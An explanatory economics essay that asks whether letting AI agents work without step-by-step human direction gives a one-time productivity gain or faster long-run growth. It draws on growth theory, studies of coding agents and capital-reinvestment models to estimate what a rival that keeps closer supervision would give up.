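# Does autonomous AI give a one-time productivity gain or lasting faster growth?

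## One-time gains and faster growth: the difference and why it matters

Economists distinguish between level effects and growth effects. A level effect raises an economy's output by a fixed proportion but leaves its long-run growth rate unchanged. A growth effect raises the long-run growth rate, so the gap with an economy without the change keeps widening. The distinction matters to firms and states considering whether to hold back autonomous AI agents, which are AI systems that carry out long stretches of work without a person approving each step, because it affects how much output they would give up.

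Suppose two rivals of equal size use similar AI, but one lets its agents work on their own while the other keeps people directing them step by step, perhaps because it worries about mistakes or losing control. The first rival then produces, for illustration, 20% more than the second. That extra output is the autonomy premium. If autonomy has a level effect, the gap will still be 20% in ten years and in a hundred, but if it has a growth effect, the gap will keep widening.

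A chart with a logarithmic vertical axis shows the difference. Equal distances on this axis represent equal ratios, so an economy growing at a constant rate appears as a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. A level effect raises the line without changing its slope, while a growth effect changes the slope. In *On the Mechanics of Economic Development*, the economist Robert Lucas (1988) defined both terms by how a change affects the height and slope of an economy's "balanced growth path", the path on which output and capital grow at constant rates.

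Output climbs gradually from the lower line to the higher one as firms buy the new tools and retrain their staff, and the economy grows faster during the climb. This temporary rise is called transitional growth, and it causes most of the confusion between one-time gains and faster growth. Lucas gives the example of removing an inefficiency that had reduced an economy's output by 5%, which he considered an enormous effect. Spread over ten years, the gain adds half a percentage point a year to growth, and nothing after that. Transitions can also take a long time. When Lucas fitted the standard growth model to American data for 1909 to 1957, the adjustment had a half-life of about eleven years, meaning the economy would take that long to cover half the distance to its new path.

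### The arithmetic of a lead

If both rivals grow at 2% a year and one gets a one-time gain of 20%, its output stays at 1.2 times the other's, though the absolute difference grows in step with the two economies. If autonomy instead gives the leader no immediate gain but adds two percentage points to its growth rate, the ratio keeps rising. With continuous compounding, it reaches R after ln(R)/0.02 years, where ln is the natural logarithm. This is about 9 years for a ratio of 1.2, 35 years for a ratio of 2 and 115 years for a ratio of 10.

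| Years elapsed | Ratio with a 20% level effect | Ratio with two extra points of growth a year | Ratio with half an extra point a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.20 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 9 | 1.20 | 1.20 | 1.05 |
| 35 | 1.20 | 2.0 | 1.19 |
| 115 | 1.20 | 10 | 1.8 |

Real countries differ in this way. Lucas compared India, where income per head grew by 1.4% a year between 1960 and 1980, with South Korea, where it grew by 7%. At those rates, incomes double every fifty years in India and every ten in South Korea. An Indian would be about twice as well off as his grandfather, while a Korean would be about 32 times as well off as his.

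The US National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) argues that in the long run productivity's growth rate matters more than its level, because small differences in growth compound. That is right, but an extra half percentage point of growth a year takes 36 years to match what a one-time 20% gain delivers as soon as it is complete. A government worried about the next decade should prefer the one-time gain.

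A 20% level effect that takes ten years to arrive adds about 1.8 percentage points a year to growth while it lasts. A lasting increase in growth of two points looks almost the same over that decade, and both leave the leader about a fifth ahead at the end of it. Ten years of output data would therefore not be enough to tell the two apart without some knowledge of the mechanism.

A 20% lead in output is also a lead in time. If the restrained rival grows at rate g, it reaches the leader's present output after ln(1.2)/g years. At 2% growth, that takes about nine years. For a technology that improves threefold a year, g is ln(3), or about 1.1, and the same lead equals two months. AI has improved at roughly that speed. *Generative AI at the Crossroads* (Baily, Byrne and colleagues, 2025) cites an estimate that better algorithms halved the cost of training a model of a given size about every eight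 months through 2024, or a 2.8-fold improvement a year. A developer in such a field that spends two extra months on checks before each release will trail by about 20%, and the lag will stay at 20% as long as the delay stays at two months.

### From Solow to Jones

The distinction comes out of the theory of economic growth, where leading opinion on what belongs on which side of it has shifted twice.

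Robert Solow's 1956 paper *A Contribution to the Theory of Economic Growth* models an economy that saves a constant share of its output and invests it in capital. If people start saving a larger share, capital and income per worker rise. But each additional machine adds less output than the one before, while a growing workforce needs more machines every year just to keep everyone equipped. Eventually the extra saving only maintains capital per worker at its new, higher level, and output grows at its old rate again. Technical progress can add to that rate, but it is determined outside the model, and saving does not speed it up. More saving therefore has a level effect, which means it makes society richer without permanently raising its growth rate.

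The result depends on diminishing returns to capital. Solow himself noted an exception, in which extra capital stays productive enough, and people save enough, that the economy never settles into a steady state and income per head rises without limit.

Three decades later Lucas still thought economists neglected Solow's conclusion. A whole economy's growth rate, he wrote, is "not an easy thing to move around". He pointed out that under Solow's theory even removing trade barriers, which many economists credited with growth miracles, has only a level effect. He also thought the theory explained why centrally planned economies grew about as fast as market economies despite their notorious waste, since waste lowers output without lowering its growth rate. The example looks weak now, because Soviet growth had already been slowing for years when he wrote. But the same reasoning applies to a rival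 that accepts some inefficiency for the sake of safety, which under Solow's theory could still grow as fast as its competitors.

Lucas was not satisfied with that world because it could not account for India and South Korea. He built a model in which people divide their time between producing and acquiring skills, and many of its results depend on one assumption. If a given percentage gain in skill takes the same effort however skilled people already are, the share of time they devote to learning permanently sets the growth rate, and a more patient society does grow faster. If gains get harder as skill accumulates, learning gradually stops driving growth. With the first assumption, and one plausible choice about how people value future consumption, the fitted model implied that American consumption per head ought to have been growing about two percentage points a year faster than it was.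 Lucas drew no policy conclusion from this. His model fitted the American data exactly as well as Solow's did, so half a century of data could not distinguish between them, the same difficulty as with the ambiguous decade above.

*Endogenous Technological Change*, published by Paul Romer in 1990, attributed growth to research that firms undertake for profit. Unlike a machine, a new design can be used by any number of people at once. In Romer's model, the stock of human capital determines the growth rate, and the market puts too little of that capital into research. Integration into world markets raises the growth rate in this model, whereas in Solow's theory opening an economy to trade has only a level effect.

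Industrial countries had expanded research enormously, but their growth had not sped up, as it should have if a larger research sector means permanently faster growth. Charles Jones (1995) showed this in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth* and proposed a modified version of Romer's model that fits the data. Growth in his model still comes from research, but the long-run rate depends only on things that economists usually take as fixed from outside, such as population growth. Economists call this semi-endogenous growth. Ideas get harder to find, so steady growth needs ever more research input. In this model, most of the factors that Romer and Lucas had treated as changing the long-run growth rate change only the level of output. *From Balanced Growth to Innovation Cycles* (Le Van, Nguyen-Trong and colleagues, 2026) still makes this distinction between level and growth. In its model, saving,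 the efficiency of research and the share of resources that goes to research change the long-run level of output and the path towards it, but not the long-run growth rate.

Instead of following Jones, other economists repaired Romer's model by letting research spread over a growing number of products, which fits the same evidence and keeps lasting growth effects. Jones's own later work also suggests that level effects can matter for decades. Jones (2002), in *Sources of U.S. Economic Growth in a World of Ideas*, argued that 80% of recent American growth came from steady rises in education levels and in the share of people in research, each rise giving its own bout of transitional growth. This was so even though income per head had followed a nearly straight line on a logarithmic chart for more than a century, which looks like an economy on its long-run path. In a later paper on the past and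 future of growth, Jones repeats that although all long-run growth comes from population growth in theory, this has been far from true in the United States over the past 75 years. Such growth must eventually end, since the share of people doing research cannot rise forever. But for anybody who has to compete in the meantime, fifty years of successive level effects are hard to distinguish from a growth effect.

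### Light bulb, dynamo and microscope

Baily and colleagues, who work at the Brookings Institution and the US Federal Reserve, sort inventions by how long they raise growth. They then ask where generative AI, which produces text, code and images, belongs.

Their light bulb is an example of a simple level effect. Cheap electric light made workplaces safer and easier to see in. Productivity grew faster while firms were installing it, and the extra growth stopped once every workplace had it. If autonomy is like the light bulb, the unrestrained rival gains its premium while it hands tasks over to agents, and its growth returns to trend when it runs out of suitable tasks.

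The electric dynamo raised productivity for longer than the light bulb did. At first it replaced the belts that carried power from a steam engine to the machines, which saved energy. Then firms found that machines with their own motors could stand anywhere, so they rearranged their factories and productivity rose again. Baily and colleagues describe this as a series of overlapping light-bulb effects, each a one-time gain. Technologies of this type, which economists call general-purpose technologies, also keep improving, so the productivity level that firms are adjusting towards keeps rising. This predicts that AI will bring one gain after another, as firms reorganise their work around agents and the agents get better. Growth stays above trend for as long as new gains keep coming, which the mechanism does not guarantee.

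The compound microscope is an invention of a method of invention because it made research more productive. Baily and colleagues expect such inventions to bring a sustained increase in productivity growth because they lower the cost of research and development. These inventions come closest to a growth effect. A rival whose agents run research on their own might discover things faster every year, and the discoveries would accumulate. How long the faster growth lasts depends on which growth theory is right. In Romer's model, cheaper research raises the growth rate permanently. In Jones's model, and explicitly in that of Le Van and colleagues, more efficient research gives a long transition to a higher level, after which growth returns to its old rate.

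Baily and colleagues conclude that generative AI is both a general-purpose technology, like the dynamo, and a tool for research, like the microscope. They find the clearest evidence for continuing improvement in the core technology and the weakest for widespread adoption. In a 2025 survey by the consultancy McKinsey, more than 80% of firms using generative AI saw no tangible effect on their earnings. Yet Baily and colleagues forecast a contribution to the level of labour productivity, and they do not try to say how long it will take. The effect on annual growth depends heavily on that period. They mention a Goldman Sachs forecast that generative AI will eventually raise American labour productivity by 15%. Spread over ten years, that would add 1.4 percentage points a year to growth. It would add less than 0.3 points a year if it took fifty years, which is about how long computing took to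 go from its basic inventions to a productivity surge.

The typology needs adjusting for the two rivals because both have AI. If the underlying models improve every year, the restrained rival's output rises too. Baily and colleagues count agents among the innovations that generative AI has set off, which would make generative AI the dynamo and autonomy one of the light bulbs that followed from it. The gap between the rivals keeps widening only if the side that lets its agents act alone improves faster than the other. This could happen if its agents start the next experiment at night while the other side's agents wait until morning for someone to approve it.

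### What holding back would cost

A one-time gain limits how far a rival that holds back on autonomous AI can fall behind. If the gain is 20%, the rival produces 83% of what the leader produces, and the gap never gets wider than that. A state can plan around such a gap, since a fifth more workers and capital would roughly make up for it, and so would an ally a fifth of its size. A firm may not be able to, because a lasting 20% disadvantage can put it out of business in a market where customers all go to the cheapest supplier.

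A growth effect widens the gap between the leader and a restrained rival without limit. If the leader grows two percentage points a year faster, the rival's share of their combined output falls from a half to a third after 35 years and to an eleventh after 115. Compensation also has to keep growing, because an amount that closes the gap this year will fall short next year. If the leader's growth rate also rises with its size, which economists call hyperbolic growth, the gap widens even faster.

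The comparison changes if restraint is temporary. Under a level effect, a rival that waits ten years before giving its agents autonomy closes the whole 20% gap once it has gone through the transition. It loses ten years of extra output but does not stay behind. Under a growth effect of two points, the same wait puts the leader 22% ahead, and that lead remains if both sides then grow at 4%. Under the same growth effect, a one-year pause would leave the rival about 2% behind, and adopting autonomy later would not close that gap unless the rival could also copy what the leader learned in the meantime.

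## How large the gain from autonomy is, and why it arrives as a step

The autonomy premium is hard to measure because almost every study of AI and productivity compares people who have AI with people who do not. Filippucci, Gal and Schief, in *Supplemental Appendix to “Aggregate Productivity Gains from AI”*, average seven such studies, which cover customer service, writing, consulting and programming. The mean gain is 37%, or 31% without the programming studies. Both rivals get that gain because both use AI, and the autonomy premium is in addition to it. The best evidence on the premium is from software development, where autonomous agents came into wide use early.

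### What autonomous agents add to coding

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, the main website where programmers store and share code. They combined the public record of each developer's work with Microsoft's internal data on AI tool use, and distinguished three generations of tool. Autocomplete, from 2022, suggests code as the developer types. Interactive agents, from early 2025, write and edit whole files while the developer watches and approves the changes. Autonomous agents, from May 2025, take on a task such as fixing a bug, work on it alone on a remote machine and return a finished proposal. The difference between interactive and autonomous agents is close to the difference between the two rivals, although a person still reviews the autonomous agent's work at the end.

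Developers tend to take up a new tool when they are about to be busy, so a simple before-and-after comparison would count work they would have done anyway as an effect of the tool. To avoid this, Demirer and colleagues ran a matched event study. They paired each adopter with a developer who had been about as active over the preceding twelve weeks and who had submitted work on the same date one year earlier. They chose the earlier year because many developers who appeared not to use AI in 2025 were probably using it privately. They tracked the difference within each pair for thirty weeks, as a percentage of each developer's own earlier output. Their main measure is the number of commits, the sets of related changes that programmers save to a project's history.

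In weeks 21 to 30, autocomplete raised commits by 36%, interactive agents by 109% and autonomous agents by 34%, each relative to developers' output before they adopted the tool. Adding these up and rounding gives the study's headline figures of 40% more commits with autocomplete, 140% more with autocomplete and interactive agents, and 180% more with all three.

Most of that 180% comes from tools that a cautious rival would use too, so the premium is only the gain from the last step. That gain is 17% more commits using the rounded figures (2.8/2.4), or about 14% using the unrounded ones (2.786/2.450). The same division works for other measures of output. In the table below, output before any AI tool is set to 1. A pull request is a proposal to merge a finished set of changes into a project, and a release is a packaged version for users.

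| Weekly output | Autocomplete and interactive agents | Autonomous agents added | Step from autonomy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code | 10.70 | 17.28 | 62% |
| Files changed | 3.38 | 3.90 | 16% |
| Commits | 2.45 | 2.79 | 14% |
| Pull requests | 1.77 | 2.48 | 41% |
| Projects worked on | 1.39 | 1.53 | 10% |
| Releases | 1.31 | no estimate | no estimate |

The combined gain from all the tools shrinks from 180% for commits to 50% for projects and 30% for releases. The study attributes none of the 30% to autonomous agents because they cannot publish a release themselves. It attributes 10% to autocomplete and 20% to interactive agents. If autonomous agents indirectly helped people to release more software, the 20% includes that help. There is little sign of it among developers who adopted OpenAI's Codex, one of the two autonomous agents in the study, whose releases rose by 0.2%, with a standard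 error of 4.3 percentage points.

The 41% for pull requests is the least informative figure in the last column, because these agents produce a pull request at the end of every task. The 10% for projects is closer to a measure of finished output.

Even the 14% for commits may be too high for a firm. It averages percentage changes across individuals, and the largest changes came from people who had been doing very little. In the least active quarter of developers, who made about one commit every three weeks, autonomous agents added commits equal to 105% of their earlier output. In the most active quarter, who made about twenty commits a week, they added 7%. When the effects of all three tools are added up for this group, the step from autonomy is only about 4%, and busy developers write most of a firm's code. The method also attributes to autonomy every commit an autonomous agent writes, even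 if the developer would otherwise have done the work with an interactive tool. This shifts some of the interactive tool's effect to autonomy.

The gain also faded. Commits by autonomous agents equalled 85% of developers' earlier output in the first ten weeks, 44% in the next ten and 34% in the last ten. Part of the early figure probably came from people trying out a new tool. The effect of interactive agents dipped and then recovered. Among early users of Anthropic's Claude Code, the recovery followed the release of a better model, Opus 4.5, in November 2025. Demirer and colleagues therefore attribute the recovery mainly to better models, which the restrained rival also has, and less to practice.

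As a check, they applied the same method to two tools without AI. A paid GitHub subscription had no lasting effect on commits, while Docker, a tool for packaging software, was followed by a lasting rise of 23%. Some of that rise may be a real productivity gain, so they treat 23% as an upper limit on the error caused by people adopting tools in busy periods. An error that large would matter little for the 109% estimate for interactive agents, but a good deal for the 34% estimate for autonomous ones.

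The study has other limits, so the true figure could be higher or lower. It covers only public projects, so it misses most commercial software. The public record identifies only about a quarter of the people who used GitHub's autonomous agent, though it captures 73% of those people's use of it. The study's data end in March 2026 and describe the agents of 2025. Later agents can do longer tasks with fewer mistakes, which should raise the premium, but they also make interactive work faster.

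### From more code to more use

Demirer and colleagues also looked at whether people used the extra software. Their figures cover all AI tools together. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month before 2025 to about 100,000 in April 2026. New extensions for the Chrome browser rose from about 5,000 a month in 2023 to 13,000, and new apps in Google's app store rose from 42,000 a month to 60,000 after years of decline. Growth did not accelerate on SourceForge, an older site for desktop software.

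The additional apps did not increase total use. In the Apple, Google and Chrome stores, each month's new apps together attracted no more ratings or downloads in their first three months than earlier, smaller groups had. The share of new iPhone apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from 79% to 86%. Either the additional apps are poor or people have no more attention to give, and we cannot tell which from the data. Under either explanation, a firm would not outgrow its rival by having agents write more software. However, ratings and downloads are a crude measure of an app's value, and a year may be too short for good apps to find users.

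### Projects that already used AI

In *AI IDEs or Autonomous Agents?*, Agarwal, He and Vasilescu (2026) studied two groups of whole projects. In 401 projects, agents were the first visible AI tool, while another 117 had already used a code editor with built-in AI. They looked at each project before and after its first pull request from an agent, and compared each group with similar projects that had not adopted agents.

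In projects where agents were the first AI tool, monthly commits rose by 36% on average and lines of code by 77%. The gain was largest at the start, with commits more than doubling in the month of adoption. In projects where developers already had AI in their editors, commits rose by 3%, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. These projects had 16% to 28% more commits in the first three months, but by the sixth month they had an estimated 35% or so fewer than they would have had without agents. The monthly figures are noisy because there are so few projects.

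The projects that already had AI give the better estimate of the autonomy premium, because the other 401 mix it with the gain from using AI at all. For them, the paper's standard error implies a 95% interval from about 14% fewer commits to 23% more. That range includes the 14% step estimated by Demirer and colleagues, so the two studies are compatible, but it also includes zero. These projects were larger and far more popular than the others, and their maintainers may have been stricter about what they accepted. Agarwal and colleagues could not see how heavily each project used its agents.

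Code quality fell in both groups. Warnings from a program that scans code for likely faults rose by about 18%, though the rise in the smaller group could be due to chance. A measure of how hard the code is to follow rose by about 39% and stayed high after the extra speed had gone. Developers have to read and change that code later, so the added complexity may slow future work and offset part of the early gain. In the projects that already had AI, however, complexity was elevated two months before they adopted their first agent, so agents cannot be the whole cause.

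### Why a cleaner experiment failed

A randomised experiment would avoid most of these problems, and METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to run one. Developers listed tasks from their own open-source projects, and METR randomly assigned each task to be done with or without AI. In METR's first study, in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39% longer). METR started a second study in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who returned from the first study took 18% less time with AI (interval 38% less to 9% more), and the newcomers took 4% less (interval 15% less to 9% more).

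METR considers the new figures unreliable and probably too low, because the experiment was losing the people and tasks that AI helped most. Many developers no longer wanted to do half their work without AI, so the most enthusiastic stayed away. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Of those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks because they did not want to risk having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting jobs that would take him twenty hours but only two with AI.

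METR's experiment also had trouble measuring the effect of autonomy. Developers who ran several agents at once could not say how long a task had taken, because they worked on something else while the agents were busy. Being free to do other work is the main attraction of an agent that works alone, and an experiment that times one task after another will miss that benefit. METR was also comparing AI with no AI. Isolating the autonomy premium would require randomly assigning tasks to supervised and unsupervised agents and measuring everything the developer finished that week.

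### Weak links

The gain shrinks from lines of code to releases because production needs many tasks done together, and where one task cannot easily replace another, the slowest ones limit the total. Economists call these slow tasks weak links. Charles Jones points out in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026) that a desktop computer gives its owner 100 million times as many transistors as people had in the 1970s, without making the owner 100 million times as productive.

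How much output can rise depends on two numbers. The first, q, is the share of total costs that goes to the tasks AI takes over. The second, σ, is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily producers can swap one task for another. If a task's price falls 1% relative to other tasks, producers use σ% more of it relative to those tasks. When σ is below one, a task that gets cheaper takes a shrinking share of total spending, and the other tasks matter more.

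A standard production function combines the automated input x with the remaining human input e:

Y = [q·x^ρ + (1 − q)·e^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Both inputs start at 1. If AI multiplies x by A and leaves e as it was, output rises by the factor [q·A^ρ + (1 − q)]^(1/ρ). With σ below one, ρ is negative, so A^ρ shrinks towards zero as A grows. Even if the automated tasks become free and unlimited, output rises only by the factor

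(1 − q)^(−σ/(1 − σ))

Jones uses σ = 0.5, which makes the exponent −1 and the factor 1/(1 − q). Software makes up about 2% of the American economy. If tasks that account for 2% of costs become free, output rises by a factor of 1/0.98, or about 2%. If tasks that account for half of all costs become free, output doubles. With σ = 0.25, the exponent is −1/3, and making that same half free raises output by a factor of only 1.26.

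Demirer and colleagues obtained the lower value of σ by fitting a chain of such functions to their results for autocomplete. In the fitted model, each stage depends 75% on the stage below it and 25% on new human effort. Code passes through five more stages before it becomes a release, so its weight in a release is 0.75 to the fifth power, or 24%. With q = 24%, the formula shows that unlimited free code would raise releases by about 9% if human effort at every later stage stayed the same. The measured effect of autocomplete on releases, 10%, is already about that large.

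We can use the same model to estimate the figure missing from the table. Passing the step in projects, from 1.39 to 1.53, through the model's final stage gives about 5% more releases from autonomy. This estimate is rough because the model is highly stylised, as Demirer and colleagues say, and holds human effort constant, whereas developers would spend some of the time they save on reviewing and releasing. The model also underpredicts what interactive agents achieve in the middle stages, presumably because those agents help with more than writing code.

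Weak links explain why the gain from autonomy should arrive as a step, raising the level of output but not its later growth rate. Suppose that directing AI step by step takes up 20% of a firm's costs. If the firm stops doing it, output rises by at most 25% when the elasticity of substitution between tasks (σ) is 0.5, and by at most 8% when σ is 0.25. The firm can make this gain only once. After that, output depends on the work that people still do, such as deciding what to build, checking the result and finding customers, and autonomy has not made that work grow any faster.

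There are two exceptions to this conclusion. The first is continued automation. With σ = 0.5, raising the automated share of tasks from 50% to 60% raises the limit from 2 to 2.5 times the original output, but going from 90% to 95% raises it from 10 to 20 times. The steps get larger as fewer human tasks remain, and the limit disappears when none are left. *Past Automation and Future A.I.* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026) simulates how fast these steps might happen.

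The other possibility is that human direction becomes the last weak link. So far both rivals have had the same weak links, apart from supervision, but in that case only the restrained rival would face a ceiling on output. With σ = 0.5 and human direction at 10% of that rival's original costs, its output could never exceed ten times the starting level, however good its AI became. The unrestrained rival would have no ceiling, and its premium would grow with every improvement in the models. Software development in early 2026 was far from that point, since review, release and a shortage of users held back everybody.

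### Growth forecasts that describe a level

Many forecasts of extra annual growth, including the Goldman Sachs one, take a one-time gain and spread it over several years. The best-known example is Daron Acemoglu's 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*, now mainly of historical interest because its inputs came from early tools. *AI and Growth* (Aghion and Bunel, 2024) sets out the formula Acemoglu used. He multiplied the share of the economy's tasks that AI could affect (about 20%) by the fraction of those where using it would be profitable within ten years (23%), the average saving in labour costs (27%) and labour's share of the value produced (57%). The result is a 0.7% rise in total factor productivity (output per unit of all inputs combined), or 0.07 percentage points a year over ten years.

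Aghion and Bunel kept the formula but disputed the inputs. They thought that AI could affect 60% of tasks, that falling computing costs would make it worthwhile in half of them, and that the savings would average 40%. This gives a productivity gain of 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year, within a range from 0.07 to 1.24. The two forecasts differ almost tenfold in the size of the gain, but in both it is a one-time step. Aghion and Bunel write that the rise in growth would be temporary, ending once the whole economy had adopted AI. They expect a permanent rise only if AI also speeds up the discovery of new ideas, which they leave out of the estimate.

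They also looked at earlier technologies. During Europe's wave of electrification, labour productivity growth rose from 1.8% a year to 3.1% in 1921–1932, then fell to 1.4%. In the United States, the computing boom raised it from 1.4% to 2.2%, but it fell to 1.0% after 2007. Both times growth ended up lower than before the boom, though the 1930s and the years after 2007 also had other troubles.

The OECD's *Miracle or Myth?*, also by Filippucci, Gal and Schief, estimates that AI will add 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year to total factor productivity growth over a decade, or between 2.5% and 6% in total. In *The Projected Impact of Generative AI on Future Productivity Growth*, Arnon (2025) expects AI to raise American output by 1.5% by 2035, nearly 3% by 2055 and 3.7% by 2075. He projects that the boost to growth will be strongest in the early 2030s and then fade to less than 0.04 percentage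 points a year. He attributes the remaining boost to shifts between sectors.

The economist Tom Cunningham's *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth* (2025) lists the main forecasts by the extra growth they imply each year, which hides these differences. One entry is 2.8 percentage points, from a 2023 essay by Martin Baily, Erik Brynjolfsson and Anton Korinek. They assumed that AI makes cognitive workers 30% more productive and that such work is 60% of the economy, which gives a gain of 18%, or 1.8 points a year over ten years. They added the remaining point in a separate scenario because they expected more efficient researchers to speed up innovation permanently. After ten years the 1.8 points disappear and only that one point is left. Much larger numbers in the list, such as the 18% annual growth in a model by Korinek and Donghyun Suh, come from scenarios in which machines take over every task,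 so no human weak links remain.

In *Understanding AI and Productivity* (Economic Innovation Group, 2026), Chad Syverson finds that American output per hour has grown by about 2.2% a year since mid-2022, compared with 1.5% in the 2010s. He is unsure how much of the increase is due to AI. It began while spending on AI was still small, and although industries that use more AI have improved somewhat more, the pattern is weak enough that it could be chance. If the faster pace lasted for a decade, income per head would be 7% higher than it would otherwise have been. Earlier technologies of this kind added 1 to 1.5 percentage points a year to growth for a decade or two. Syverson also warns that official statistics understate productivity while firms are retraining staff and reorganising, because they count the cost of that work but not the value of what it builds. They overstate productivity later,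 when the investment pays off. A one-time gain could therefore look like no gain at first and like faster growth later.

How long the acceleration lasts also depends on its source. Sytsma (2025), in *The Dynamics Behind Artificial Intelligence's Impact on Productivity Growth*, compared the 2010s with the years since 2023. The contribution of extra capital per worker to productivity growth rose from about 0.3 to 0.9 percentage points a year, and the contribution of a more skilled workforce rose from 0.2 to 0.4, while total factor productivity improved only modestly. The comparison does not show how much of this AI caused. But if most of the pickup comes from more capital per worker, Solow's theory implies that it will fade as the returns to capital diminish.

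## Reinvesting the gain in more capital and computing power

A firm or state that stops directing its AI step by step gains productivity only once, but it can keep reinvesting the gain. The gain raises its profit, which it can invest in machines and chips that raise output and profit again. Normally each round of reinvestment adds much less than the one before. If every round added as much as the last, a one-time gain would turn into faster growth.

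### Why the rounds shrink

Economists often describe a country's output with the formula

Y = M·K^α·L^(1−α)

where K is capital (buildings, machines, chips), L is labour and M is total factor productivity. The exponent α is capital's share of income, traditionally about a third. It also measures how quickly returns diminish, since 1% more capital raises output by only α%.

Suppose autonomy raises M by 20% and the country keeps investing the same fraction of its output. Output is immediately 20% higher, and so is investment, which eventually makes the capital stock 20% larger. With α at a third, the extra capital adds 6.3% to output. Investing the same fraction of that gain eventually adds another 2.0%, the next round adds 0.7%, and the total gain in output approaches 31%.

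For any productivity gain m, these rounds multiply to a long-run rise in output per worker of m^(1/(1−α)). Jones (2015), in *The Facts of Economic Growth*, gets the same exponent by rearranging the production function. Leaving out education, his equation is

Y/L = M^(1/(1−α)) · (K/Y)^(α/(1−α))

In Solow's model, the ratio of capital to output, K/Y, settles at a value that depends on the saving rate and the growth of the labour force. A higher M does not change that value, so in the long run only the first term rises. A 20% gain in M eventually raises output to 1.31 times its old level if α is a third, 1.58 times if it is 0.6 and 6.2 times if it is 0.9. In all three cases, the gain raises the level of output without changing its long-run growth rate. As AI takes over work, the income from that work goes to whoever owns the AI, so α should rise towards the higher values.

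US growth from 1948 to 2013 fits the model. Jones finds that output per hour grew by 2.5% a year over that period. Productivity contributed 2.0 percentage points of this, including the effect of the capital that firms bought because productivity had risen. Changes in the ratio of capital to output contributed 0.1 points, as investment grew about as fast as output.

The same reasoning applies to AI companies. In *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, Wachter and Wachter (2026) estimate how large a jump in productivity would justify the capital spending of Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle. That spending totals $2.45 trillion for 2024 to 2027, including forecasts for the last two years. They estimate that the jump would have to raise the AI sector's output by 93% with its existing equipment, and by a factor of 2.7 once its capital has caught up. The second figure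 comes from applying the Solow multiplier to the first (1.93^1.5 = 2.7).

After that, the loop stops. If productivity does not jump again, the five companies' investment falls from an estimated $1.09 trillion in 2027 to $441 billion a year by 2031, all of it spent on replacing old equipment. That scenario adds a total of about 5 percentage points to American GDP by 2030. The most extreme scenario adds 58 points, but it assumes two further jumps in productivity, which reinvestment only amplifies.

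Wachter and Wachter infer the productivity jump from what companies spend, so they would get the same result even if companies were investing the wrong amount. *The AI investment race* (2026), a working paper from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), which serves central banks, suggests that companies may be investing too much. In its model, firms compete for a few dominant positions and invest about 1.5 times the efficient amount. The true productivity jump could therefore be well below 93%.

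### When capital can do the work of labour

The rounds shrink because extra machines have the same number of people to work with. If AI and robots could do everything people do, twice as many machines would simply produce twice as much. Output would be Y = BK, where B is the output from each unit of capital. A country that invests a fraction s of its output and loses a fraction d of its capital to wear each year then grows at the rate

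g = sB − d

With s at 20%, d at 5% and B at 0.5, growth is 5% a year. A 20% autonomy premium raises B to 0.6 and growth to 7%. The premium therefore raises the growth rate as well as immediately raising output by 20%, whereas in Solow's standard case it raised only the level of output in the long run.

The table below shows the leader's output as a multiple of its rival's after a 20% productivity gain. Both initially grow at 5% a year, and 5% of their capital wears out each year.

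| Capital's share (α) | At once | After 10 years | After 35 years | After 100 years | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.20 | 1.26 | 1.30 | 1.31 | 1.31 |
| 0.6 | 1.20 | 1.32 | 1.48 | 1.57 | 1.58 |
| 0.9 | 1.20 | 1.42 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 6.2 |
| 1 (capital does everything) | 1.20 | 1.47 | 2.4 | 8.9 | no limit |

If people still earn a tenth of all income, the gain is strictly a level effect, but after 35 years the leader produces twice as much as its rival. If capital did all the work, it would produce 2.4 times as much. A government planning for the next few decades therefore has little reason to care whether the gain is a level effect or lasting faster growth.

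Even with a growth effect of this type, the restrained rival can match the leader's growth rate by investing more. Growth depends on s times B, so a rival with B at 0.5 can also grow at 7% if it invests 24% of its output. It then consumes 0.38 for each unit of capital, compared with 0.48 for the leader. The higher investment stops the gap from widening but never makes up the initial 20%.

AI hardware has to be more productive to sustain growth, because it wears out or becomes obsolete quickly. Wachter and Wachter assume a useful life of four years, or depreciation of 25% a year. With s still at 20%, B must exceed 1.25 for the capital stock to grow. If B is 1.5, growth is 5%, and a 20% premium raises growth to 11%. The premium adds three times as many percentage points as before because each unit of capital has to be three times as productive to sustain the same growth.

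The expression sB − d also appears in the model in Korinek and Suh's *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024), where it helps determine whether wages collapse. If capital accumulates too slowly compared with automation, wages eventually fall to the cost of using a machine for the same work.

Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive growth from AI automation*, model an economy that invests partly in ordinary capital and partly in AI systems that each do one person's job. If each system costs $15,000 and the economy saves 20% of its output, growth exceeds 30% a year without any technical progress. Growth in the model rises in proportion to productivity, so 20% higher productivity would raise it from 30% to 36%.

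That result is sensitive to the cost. Erdil and Besiroglu derived the $15,000 from 2023 hardware prices and an estimate of how much computation the human brain does. With a brain estimate ten times higher, which they consider possible, the same formula gives growth of about 6%. They also left out the cost of robots and the effect of such large purchases on chip prices. Hardware has become cheaper since 2023, which raises the growth estimate. They expected prices to halve about every two and a half years.

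### What must not become scarce

Solow assumed that doubling both capital and labour doubles output, which he noted rules out scarce resources that nobody can make more of, such as land. The limiting case needs the same assumption and also needs capital to replace labour. If anything essential runs short, B falls as capital accumulates, and the premium again has only a level effect.

Land and energy are distant limits for the world as a whole. Erdil and Besiroglu note that only about 1.5% of habitable land is built up and that the sunlight reaching the Earth carries about a thousand times the energy people use. Output could grow perhaps a hundredfold before land ran short, even without more efficient land use. A hundredfold increase would take 92 years at 5% growth and 66 years at 7%. A single country, or a company looking for a site with a power connection, can hit these limits sooner.

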